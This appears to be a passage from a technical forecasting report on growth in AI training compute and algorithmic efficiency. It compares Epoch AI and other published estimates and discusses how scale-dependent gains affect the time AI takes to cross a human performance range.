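Epoch AI also splits the growth since 2018 into three physical causes. Each year, the number of chips in a frontier training run grew by a factor of 1.69, the length of a run by 1.53, and the speed of each chip by 1.41. These are 0.23, 0.18 and 0.15 OOMs a year, so extra chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. Among the five largest runs, extra chips account for nearly half of the growth.

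The growth rates of the three factors multiply to 3.6 times a year, while total growth in the same study is 4.2 times a year. The gap arises because Epoch doesn't know all three quantities for every model. Among the models where it does, the product of the three grew 4.3 times a year. Developers may also be getting slightly more computation out of each chip, perhaps 1.1 times as much each year, but Epoch has figures on this for only 22 models.

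According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 4.8 a year since 2020, partly because training runs have become longer. If every run had lasted equally long, compute would have grown by a factor of only 3.2 a year (0.51 OOMs). Epoch AI expects run lengths to level off at around nine months, perhaps in 2027. Compute growth would then slow unless developers added chips at a faster rate.

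### The rate in late 2026

Epoch AI published an estimate in November 2026 that training compute for frontier language models grows five-fold a year, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% interval is four to six times a year, or 0.60 to 0.78 orders of magnitude (OOMs).

The most recent part of this trend has the least data. The largest run Epoch knows of is still Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 after about 5 × 10^26 FLOP of training. That is 1,600 times as much as GPT-3 took five years earlier, or growth of 4.2 times a year. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, it would have reached about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026. It is hard to check whether any run did, because Epoch has had limited data on closed models since early 2025 (*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026).

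The growth of companies' total computing power is indirect evidence of how fast training compute grows. OpenAI's total grew about fourfold a year, from the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that spending on computing is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Computing power has probably grown faster than spending, because a dollar buys more computing each year. These figures are consistent with training compute growing four to five times a year, but they also include computing used for experiments and for serving customers, so a company's largest training run can grow faster or slower than its total.

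### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

Until 2025, OpenAI increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue that pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier.

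The reason is how OpenAI divided its compute between pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Post-training then shapes how it uses what it has learned, increasingly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes successful approaches more likely. Most language models used to get about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make post-training far more productive, so a model could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. Epoch stresses that the tenfold reduction is rough and varies between benchmarks.

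OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But reinforcement learning takes a lot of experimentation, which is slower and more expensive on a large model, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors to release something soon. It was also short of chips. An Epoch analyst told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a 10^27 FLOP run would have used around half of them for three months.

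This comparison covers only the final training run. With experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's research computing budget rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

GPT-5 barely affects a trend drawn through the largest training runs, because the trend includes only models at that scale, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 4. This is a problem for estimating crossing times, because the first AI to match the best humans may not be the one with the most training compute. Epoch notes that most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. That implies growth of less than 1.6 times a year, or 0.19 OOMs, while the largest runs grew about fivefold a year.

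The pattern seems to have continued into 2026. The forum commenter backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that, according to Anthropic, most of the Claude models it released that year used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning. That limit is about five times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, which was released roughly three years earlier. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the statement covers only "most" of them.

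However, combining 0.19 OOMs with the usual algorithmic rate of 0.48 in the crossing-time formula would be a mistake. These models needed little extra compute because training methods were improving unusually fast. A forecaster who uses the slow physical rate needs an algorithmic rate from the same models and years.

Epoch expected the pause to be temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training compute would grow from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months, and further increases would then require a much larger total budget.

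### Which physical compute to count

That shift also affects whether a user should count reinforcement learning. While it was 1% of the total, leaving it out made almost no difference. If it grows to match pretraining over two years, total compute rises by an extra factor of two, which adds 0.15 OOMs a year to the growth rate. Pretraining growth of 4.5 times a year then corresponds to total growth of 6.3 times. The width and the growth rate have to count the same compute, so a width read from pretraining scaling laws goes with growth in pretraining compute, while a width measured on finished reasoning models should go with growth in total compute. Users need to check what published figures include, since Epoch's database records fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) separately from its main compute figure. It is also unclear whether a small model's total should include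 the compute of a larger model that generated its training data.

The industry-wide rate is the natural choice for estimating when the first AI anywhere will reach a given level. An estimate for a single company's models could use that company's own trend, but these trends are noisy. The interval for OpenAI's growth rate runs from 2.5 to 10.2 times a year, or 0.40 to 1.01 OOMs a year. Before GPT-5, a line through OpenAI's flagship GPT models alone gave 10.9 times a year, with a wide interval of 4 to 63 because it had only five points.

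Specialised systems follow no such trend. Epoch's estimates of AlphaGo's training compute rise fivefold in four months, from 3.8 × 10^20 FLOP in October 2015 to 1.9 × 10^21 in January 2016. Training compute for OpenAI's Dota 2 video game programs grew 7.5 times a year, from 6.0 × 10^20 FLOP in August 2017 to 6.7 × 10^22 in December 2019. DeepMind's MuZero, a 2019 successor to AlphaZero, used less than half as much compute as AlphaZero.

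A system trained with 10^23 FLOP today uses about 1/5,000 as much compute as Grok 4 did. If its method scales and its developer has the money and data, the developer can buy 100 times as much compute for the next version. The system could then cross a range of 2 OOMs in the time it takes to prepare and complete one training run. At the frontier rate of physical compute growth, the same range would take 3.1 years. The frontier rate constrains only systems that already use nearly as much compute as anyone can assemble.

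## How fast algorithmic efficiency grows

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, based on language models published between 2012 and 2023. It attributes to better methods the improvement that larger models and more data can't explain. Most later estimates are higher, some as high as 20 times a year. The estimates vary partly because the data are thin, and partly because some researchers measure how fast later models catch up with a level that AI has already reached, which can be much faster than progress at the frontier.

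### A scaling law that improves with time

Ho and colleagues start from the Chinchilla scaling law, which predicts a language model's pretraining loss $L$ from its number of parameters $N$ and the number of tokens $D$ it trains on:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The other two terms are the penalties for a finite model and finite data. $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that researchers fit to results.

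Better methods reduce both penalties without any change in $N$ or $D$. Ho and colleagues assume that each penalty shrinks by a constant percentage every year, which adds an exponential factor to each term:

$$L = E + e^{-pt}\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + e^{-qt}\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here loss is the sum of an irreducible part, a model-size penalty and a data penalty. Better methods shrink the two penalties at rates $p$ and $q$ over the $t$ years from a reference year to the model's publication.

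Discounting the model-size penalty by $e^{-p}$ has the same effect as multiplying $N$ by $e^{p/\alpha}$. Parameters therefore become more efficient at the rate $p/\alpha$, and data at the rate $q/\beta$. Training compute is about $6ND$, so the two rates add up to the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency:

$$g = \frac{p}{\alpha} + \frac{q}{\beta}$$

If both rates were 0.55, for example, a developer could reach last year's loss with 1.73 times fewer parameters and 1.73 times fewer tokens, and so with a third of the compute.

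The researchers collected results for more than 400 models on three standard test texts (WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank). About 231 of the models had all the information the equation requires. The researchers tried around 90 variants of the equation and judged each by how well it predicted the results of models left out of the fit. In the preferred variant, which drops $E$ because the data could not determine it precisely, the compute required for a given loss halves every 6.1 months (90% interval 3.3 to 11.3), a gain of 3.9 times a year. Pooling the estimates from different variants gives a halving time of 7.5 months, or 3 times a year, the commonly cited figure. After a later update of the data, Epoch AI gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year (0.18 to 1.81 OOMs).

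The pooled rate implies a 22,000-fold gain from 2014 to 2023. This figure is an extrapolation, because no comparison in the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. Researchers in 2014 probably didn't train language models with enough compute to make such a comparison possible. The study also covers only pretraining.

### Tracking the cheapest model at each level

A simpler method needs no scaling law. The researcher chooses a level of performance, finds the first model that reached it, and lists each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The slope of a line fitted to the logarithm of compute against date gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that level.

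Scher (2025) applied this method to recent language models and got a median of 16× a year, according to Epoch AI's 2026 review of the estimates. Scher's overall judgement, which also uses other evidence, is 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used the method as a check on their main results in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They placed 179 models on a single capability scale by combining scores from 38 benchmarks. They then divided the scale into overlapping bands and tracked the model that used the least compute in each. The yearly fall in compute ranged from 2-fold in some bands to 400-fold in another, with a median of about 10-fold. They consider the method quite unreliable.

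The results vary so much because each line is fitted to only a few models, sometimes released close together. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed kept falling fivefold every month, it would fall 240-million-fold in a year. That figure is implausible, but less extreme cases are harder to spot. Scher's estimate for one capability level was a 30,000-fold fall per year.

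The estimated pace also depends on the performance level chosen, as Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains using image recognition. Better methods seem to have contributed little if the level is easy, because scaling up an early method would soon have reached it. But an early method might have needed an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach a hard level, so nearly all the progress is attributed to better methods. Estimates can differ by a factor of about ten depending on the benchmark and level.

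### Separating methods from compute

For their main estimate, Ho and colleagues (2025) looked at families of models that a developer had trained in several sizes with the same methods and data. Within a family, only compute can explain why one model is more capable than another. They describe capability $S$ as

$$S = k \ln F + b$$

where $F$ is training compute, $k$ is the gain from more compute, and $b$ is the quality of the methods. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average $k$ of 0.168. Among models that set a new capability record, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6, each year.

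This figure is very sensitive to $k$, which is in the denominator of an exponent. With Llama 2 alone, $k$ is 0.20 and efficiency grows 4 times a year, while with Llama 3.1, $k$ is 0.12 and efficiency grows 20 times a year. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. Ho and colleagues' intervals for the three families range from 1 to 50 times a year.

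They also estimated $k$ from all models at once and got 2.7 times a year (1.1 to 6.5), which is probably too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a line fitted through all of them attributes some of the gains from methods to compute. A regression on compute and release date together gave 20 times a year (7 to 40), but it doesn't separate the two causes well either.

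Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from a different measure of capability. An AI's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human takes, that it completes half the time. The evaluation organisation METR found that this horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If a 1% increase in effective compute lengthens the horizon by $\gamma$%, then

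$$g_A = \frac{g_H}{\gamma} - g_C$$

where $g_A$, $g_H$ and $g_C$ are the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency, the time horizon and physical compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimated $\gamma$ at about 0.45 from two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A seven-month doubling time makes $g_H$ about 1.19, so effective compute must have grown at a rate of roughly 2.6. Physical compute, growing a little under fourfold a year, accounts for about half of that. The rest, 1.27 by their estimate, amounts to 3.5 times a year, with an interval of 1.9 to 37.

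The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is what remains after subtracting physical compute growth from total growth, so overestimating physical growth makes the algorithmic rate too low by the same amount. These errors cancel when a forecaster adds the two rates to calculate a crossing time, but only if both rates come from the same study.

| Estimate | Method | Gain per year | Interval | OOMs per year |
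|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Scaling law with time trends | 3× | 1.5 to 64 | 0.48 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon growth minus compute growth | 3.5× | 1.9 to 37 | 0.54 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Returns to compute within Llama families | 6× | 1 to 50 | 0.78 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Cheapest model at each level | 10× | 2 to 400 | 1.00 |
| Scher (2025) | Cheapest model at each level | 16× | 2 to 200, around a best guess of 20 | 1.20 |
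| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Regression on compute and date | 20× | 7 to 40 | 1.30 |

A threefold gain per year is now at the low end of the published central estimates. Only side calculations, such as the 2.7 from pooling all models, and small training experiments are lower. In one such experiment, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined a public training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP. Over the period, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or 1.9 times a year. These models were tiny by current standards, and some improvements may help more at larger scales, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues.

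Epoch AI's review gives a best guess that algorithmic efficiency grows about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. Unlike the 2024 figure, this guess is meant to cover all of training, including post-training. Its author says the number might change from day to day.

Less formal evidence tends to favour the lower half of that interval. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Epoch AI estimates a gain of 2 to 5 times a year from this comparison. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4 times a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). The same post cites a rate of about 3 times a year from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025). But that rate is based on the falling price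 of running models, so it should not be combined with a width measured in training compute.

### Catching up is easier than going first

Suppose the reference algorithm would need $R$ FLOP to reach the top of the human range, and the first AI to get there uses better methods and only $C$ FLOP. Algorithmic progress has then contributed $\log_{10}(R/C)$ OOMs to the crossing. This is frontier progress, and it is hard to measure because nobody trains an old algorithm at the scale of $R$. Researchers have to extrapolate the old algorithm's scaling curve far beyond existing models.

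Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of capability after the first model has reached it. It is easier to measure because all of the models being compared exist. If every new method improved efficiency by the same factor at every scale, the two kinds of progress would be equal, and Ho and colleagues (2024) assume in their scaling law that they are. In practice, later developers have advantages that the first developer lacks.

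The main one is distillation, which means training a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took 3% as much compute to train. On a chart of performance against training compute, that looks like a 33-fold gain in efficiency. But DistilBERT could not have existed without BERT, and training both took 103% of BERT's compute. Distillation reduced the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability, but it didn't help anyone build a model better than BERT. Training weaker models on synthetic data generated by a stronger one can inflate the measured gain in the same way.

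Using the catch-up rate of algorithmic progress instead of the frontier rate can greatly shorten a crossing time. For example, if a model first matches weak humans at some task after 10^24 FLOP, and a smaller developer repeats the result two years later with 10^22, catch-up progress is 100-fold over two years, or 10 times a year. If a factor of 10 comes from imitating the larger model, and the other factor of 10 comes from methods that would help the largest training runs just as much, frontier progress is about 3.2 times a year. For a range 2 OOMs wide, with physical compute growing 4.5 times a year, the crossing time is 1.2 years at the catch-up rate and 1.7 years at the frontier rate.

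It is unclear how much distillation affects the published figures. Ho and colleagues (2025) excluded models they believed to be distilled. Adding them back lowered the main estimate from about 6× a year to about 5×, although distillation should have raised it. But developers often do not disclose whether they distilled a model, so some distilled models may have remained in the data despite the exclusions. Even a leading model can benefit from distillation. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's o3 may have been partly distilled from GPT-4.5.

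Followers also know that the level is reachable, and they may know roughly how the first developer reached it. The first model at a level may also have used more compute than it needed. If so, a later model that is merely better designed looks like a breakthrough.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), however, suggest in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that efficiency may improve faster before a capability first appears than afterwards. They argue that scaling up DQN, an early DeepMind program for playing video games, until it played Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used, or more. Catch-up measurements miss this gain because they start with AlphaGo. The argument applies most to skills that still need a comparably large algorithmic advance. Where AI has already reached the bottom of the range and existing methods keep improving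 with scale, more of the gain should come from gradual refinement.

Predicting a first crossing therefore requires the frontier rate. The estimate of 6 times a year is the closest match because it is based on models that set new records. The estimates of 3 and 3.5 are also usable, since neither depends on how little compute followers needed to repeat an old result. The estimate of 10 to 20 times a year comes from tracking the models that need the least compute to reach a given capability, so it is better suited to predicting when a smaller developer can match a skill that the leading models already have.

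### Do better laboratories use more compute?

The scaling law of Ho and colleagues (2024) assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods on any given date. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) argues that this is clearly false and that differences between laboratories' methods could bias the result in either direction.

The equation has no term for a laboratory's skill, which can bias the estimate of algorithmic progress in either direction. If the laboratories with the best methods also train on the most data, some of the benefit of their methods is attributed to the data, so the estimate of $\beta$ is too high and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. Alternatively, a laboratory with excellent methods might collect little data because it can beat its competitors without it. Data then appears to matter less than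 it does, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too high.

Whitfill has some evidence for the second kind of error. Experiments that vary the amount of data while holding the algorithm fixed give a $\beta$ of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. Since the growth rate for data in their equation is $q/\beta$, a $\beta$ nine times too small makes that rate nine times too large. The correction divides the exponent by nine, so a gain of 3 times a year becomes $3^{1/9}$, or 1.13 times a year. Crossing a range of 2 OOMs would then take 2.8 years, nearly as long as with no algorithmic progress.

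Whitfill presents this as a first pass, since the two values of $\beta$ could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data. In Whitfill's simulations, a true continuous growth rate of 45% a year could be estimated as anywhere from 16.5% to 93%, even if data and skill are only moderately correlated. These numbers depend on how much laboratories differ.

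Epoch AI's review, whose author also worked on the 2024 study, calls the objection potentially devastating. It still concludes that efficiency grows several-fold each year, because quite different methods all give rates of that size.

This agreement gives the estimates some support, but the methods are not fully independent. Several rely on the same estimates of training compute, and both Ho and colleagues (2025) and Whitfill and colleagues use the Llama 3.1 family to measure the returns to compute. Whitfill and colleagues also point out that the same bias can affect almost any estimate based on models that laboratories chose to train.

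Comparing models within a family avoids part of the problem, because they share a recipe. Controlled experiments avoid more of it. Patel and Han chose the combinations of recipe, dataset and compute themselves, so a laboratory's skill could not influence the choice. Their estimate of 1.9 times a year is lower than 3 but well above 1.13, which suggests that the ninefold correction is too severe. The true rate for pretraining could still be lower than the usual estimate.

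### Post-training is mostly missing

Most of these estimates provide little information about post-training. Ho and colleagues (2024) exclude it by design, and the newer studies measure finished models but usually have figures only for their pretraining compute. Developers publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to work out a reliable trend.

The omission matters because post-training now accounts for much of the improvement in AI. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a study based on loss would have found almost no progress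 between the two models.

Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured this kind of progress in open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same pretraining loss, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%), so about half of the progress did not require a better base model. This figure does not directly measure efficiency gains, because developers were also spending more compute on post-training and letting models think longer before answering.

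Estimates of the efficiency gain are rough. Epoch AI's review cites a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues, which found that individual post-training techniques were usually worth as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute. The roughly tenfold saving from early reasoning models falls within the same range. Neither figure is a yearly rate, since nobody knows how often such techniques will appear. The only yearly figure in the review is Anthropic's informal estimate of 3 times. Multiplying it by 3 for pretraining gives 9 times a year, which is close to Epoch AI's best guess but supports it only weakly, because Anthropic gave no reasoning or published evidence for its estimate.

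If a forecaster's width describes finished reasoning models, a rate that covers only pretraining is therefore probably too low, by an unknown amount. Even for pretraining, a rate from past data may be out of date. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

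### Rates for a single skill

These rates all describe language models in general. Progress on one narrow skill could be much faster or slower, and the best-known measurements are old. Hernandez and Brown retrained a series of image-recognition networks and counted the FLOP each needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold, which means efficiency had doubled every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7 times (0.23 OOMs) a year.

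Even this careful measurement depends on small choices. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images, and the gain would have been 30-fold if its developers had stopped there. Hernandez and Brown also adjusted how the newer networks learned early in training, which often doubled or quadrupled those networks' measured efficiency.

They collected figures for other tasks from published results:

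| Task | Fall in compute for equal performance | Period | Doubling time of efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, AlexNet level | 44-fold | 7 years | 16 months |
| Image recognition, ResNet-50 level | 10-fold | 4 years | 17 months |
| Translation, Seq2Seq level | 61-fold | 3 years | 6 months |
| Translation, GNMT level | 9-fold | 1 year | 4 months |
| Go, AlphaGo Zero level | 8-fold | 1 year | 4 months |
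| Dota 2, OpenAI Five level | 5-fold | 2 months | 25 days |

Each of the game figures comes from one research group improving its own program over a short period. At the Dota 2 rate, efficiency would grow more than 15,000-fold in a year. Hernandez and Brown warn against comparing these rates with those for image recognition and translation, where many researchers worked on the problem for longer. But they note that modest further gains over five years, 3-fold in Go and 5-fold in Dota 2, would be enough to beat the image-recognition rate.

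*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) covers a longer record of games and simulated robots. The number of training samples that programs needed to reach a given score on Atari video games halved every 10 to 18 months. For controlling simulated bodies, it halved every 5 to 24 months when the program received exact positions and speeds, and about every 4 to 9 months when it had to work from images. These halving times mean that efficiency grew by a factor of 1.4 to 8 per year. Progress was also uneven. On Atari, efficiency barely improved during 2016, then rose quickly after researchers found a new family of methods.

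Dorner measures efficiency in samples, though, and converting a width in OOMs of FLOP into a time requires a rate in FLOP. A program can learn from fewer samples by using a larger network or going over each sample several times, both of which use more compute. Sample efficiency is the better measure when experience is the scarce resource, as with a physical robot that takes an hour to gather an hour of data.

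Newer estimates for single tasks are somewhat higher than Hernandez and Brown's original figure for images, 1.7 times a year. Ho and colleagues (2024) report that Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found the compute needed for a given level of image recognition halved every nine months, an efficiency gain of 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI's comparison of gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 on MMLU, a single test that covers many subjects, gives 2 to 5 times a year.

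When a skill comes from a general-purpose language model, the frontier rate for language models is a reasonable starting point, but it may be too high if developers do not train for that skill. The tasks in Hernandez and Brown's table had all attracted heavy investment and shown visible progress, and Hernandez and Brown thought the same techniques might bring only small gains on other tasks, such as some kinds of reasoning. Benchmarks also bias the estimate upward, because developers can improve a score without improving the ability behind it.

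For a specialised system, a rate from its own field is better, preferably one that covers several years and more than one research group. The rate should also be measured at a performance level within the human range. Jane Street's Go techniques helped far more in early training than at professional level, so a rate measured at beginner level would have greatly overstated progress towards the best players.

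## Whether algorithmic and compute growth can simply be multiplied

Annual growth of 4.5 times in physical compute and 3 times in algorithmic efficiency can be multiplied to give 13.5 times a year only if a better training method saves the same factor of compute in every run. In that case, a threefold saving at 10^20 FLOP is still threefold at 10^26, and the performance curve shifts sideways without changing shape.

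Scaling laws for pretraining loss let us state the condition exactly. The part of the loss that compute can remove is $A_0C^{-\alpha_0}$ for an old method and $A_1C^{-\alpha_1}$ for a new one, where $C$ is compute. If both exponents equal $\alpha$, the old method needs $(A_0/A_1)^{1/\alpha}$ times as much compute as the new one to reach the same loss. This ratio does not depend on $C$, so the new method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale.

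A larger exponent for the new method makes its curve steeper. The two curves then cross at some amount of compute $C_\times$, and reaching equal loss requires

$$\frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C_\times} = \left(\frac{C_{\text{new}}}{C_\times}\right)^{r}, \qquad r = \frac{\alpha_1}{\alpha_0}$$

Each OOM of compute added with the new method is equivalent to $r$ OOMs added with the old one. If $r$ is 1.2, a run ten times as large has nearly 16 times the effective compute, measured by what the old method would need. The extra factor of 1.6 looks like algorithmic progress, although both runs use the same method. This scale-dependent gain stops growing when training runs stop growing.

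### From LSTMs to transformers

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues looked for gains of this kind. They wanted to know which inventions produced the 22,000-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues had estimated for language models up to 2023. Early in that period, most language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time and carry forward a running summary. The transformer, introduced in 2017, relates each token directly to the earlier ones.

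The first experiments were ablations, which each replaced one component of a modern 3.6-million-parameter transformer with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a fixed loss. Most components mattered little. A newer way of encoding word order cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, a newer activation function (the rule for how each artificial neuron responds to its input) by 1.17, and newer learning-rate schedules by less than 1.05. Two of the larger savings, about 1.9 each, came from a better method of adjusting the parameters and from rearranging the steps that keep the network's internal numbers in range.

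These savings did not multiply. The separate tests implied that four of the changes would together reduce compute by a factor of 3.43, but a transformer with all four reversed needed only 1.33 times as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T. Components from the same period work well together, so testing them one at a time exaggerates what each contributed. Multiplying the gains reported in separate papers will therefore probably give too high a yearly rate.

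In the second set of experiments, the researchers varied the scale, training transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 11 million. A transformer with the older components improved with compute almost as steeply as the modern one, so updating those components shifts the curve sideways. The LSTM's curve was clearly flatter. The modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

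A second scale-dependent gain came from the Chinchilla scaling law. Until 2022, developers followed the earlier Kaplan scaling law and put most of any extra compute into larger models. Chinchilla showed that they should increase model size and training data in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit from Chinchilla's equation, without new training runs. Their formula gives a compute saving of only about 1.2-fold at 10^20 FLOP but about 7-fold at 10^23, because Kaplan's law was nearly right at the sizes on which it had been tested.

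Gundlach and colleagues then extended both effects to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, their estimate of the compute frontier in 2025. The total gain over the LSTM is 21,400-fold. Replacing LSTMs with transformers contributes a factor of 846 and the Chinchilla correction a factor of nearly 10. Together they account for 91% of the gain, measured in orders of magnitude. For 2012 to 2023, the period Ho and colleagues studied, the total gain is 6,930-fold, or 2.2-fold a year.

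Much of the efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 depended on bigger training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares the 21,400-fold gain over that period with the gain at a constant 10^18 FLOP, which is only 155-fold. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months in the first case (3.5 times a year) and every 13 months in the second (1.9 times a year). Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the switch to transformers, a single event that forecasters cannot expect to recur at regular intervals.

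### Extrapolating over five orders of magnitude

The weakness of the 21,400-fold figure is that it extrapolates far beyond the experiments. The transformer runs went up to about 10^18 FLOP and the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17, so the extrapolation covers at least five OOMs. Epoch AI calls this heroic and notes that the strength of the scale dependence might itself change with scale. The largest known run, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is more than three OOMs beyond the end of that extrapolation.

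Over such distances, small changes in slope have a large effect on the estimated gain. With the exponents from a revised version of the study, 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, the gain by 2023 falls from 6,930-fold to 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. Making the gap between the exponents a quarter narrower or wider, while keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP as measured, gives a range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, or 1.8-fold to 2.6-fold a year over eleven years. Uncertainty in the exponents therefore affects the yearly rate much less than the total gain.

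The comparison may also have favored the transformer. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but hardly any time learning how to scale LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings could narrow the gap. They also cite earlier studies that found little or no difference in exponent between architectures, though those studies varied the amount of data instead of compute.

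Other evidence suggests that they understated how much the gains depend on scale. They counted the mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network, as a constant twofold saving. But *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), a study of more than 300 models, finds that the saving grows as a power of compute. A 17.5-billion-parameter model built to test the prediction was over seven times as efficient as a comparable model that used its whole network for every token.

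Reinforcement learning is harder to judge. It can only reinforce successes that already occur, so it may achieve little with a small model that almost never solves a problem. Forethought thinks post-training gains probably grow with scale but finds no conclusive evidence. Scale dependence also cannot explain all recent progress. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over a year in which training compute grew little, and thinks better data is the more likely cause.

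### A 2-OOM width on a steeper curve

Scale dependence changes both the width of the human range and the growth rate. The underlying argument comes from *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, where the reviewer of Davidson's report objects that Davidson multiplies hardware by software and says software should act more like an exponent on hardware.

The evidence was a speech experiment in which Droppo and Elibol (2021, *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*) trained LSTMs and transformers on up to 23,000 hours of recorded voice commands to predict the next moments of sound. Both approached the same minimum loss, but the loss above that minimum fell as compute to the power −0.167 for LSTMs and −0.197 for transformers. Halving it took 63.5 times the compute (1.80 OOMs) with an LSTM and 33.7 times (1.53 OOMs) with a transformer.

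The ratio of the exponents is 1.18. If a human range is 2 OOMs wide on the LSTM's curve, it is 2/1.18, or about 1.7 OOMs, wide on the transformer's. The range is narrower because each additional OOM adds more skill with the transformer.

Suppose that developers use transformers throughout the crossing, that physical compute grows 4.5 times a year, and that nobody improves the algorithm further. The crossing takes 1.7/0.65 = 2.6 years. If the LSTM is kept as the reference algorithm, effective compute grows by 1.18 × 0.65 = 0.77 OOMs a year, and the crossing still takes 2/0.77 = 2.6 years. Measured this way, algorithmic efficiency appears to grow by 0.12 OOMs, or 1.3 times, a year, only because runs get larger.

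Dividing the narrower width by the faster rate (1.7 / 0.77 = 2.2 years) is a mistake because it counts the steeper curve twice.

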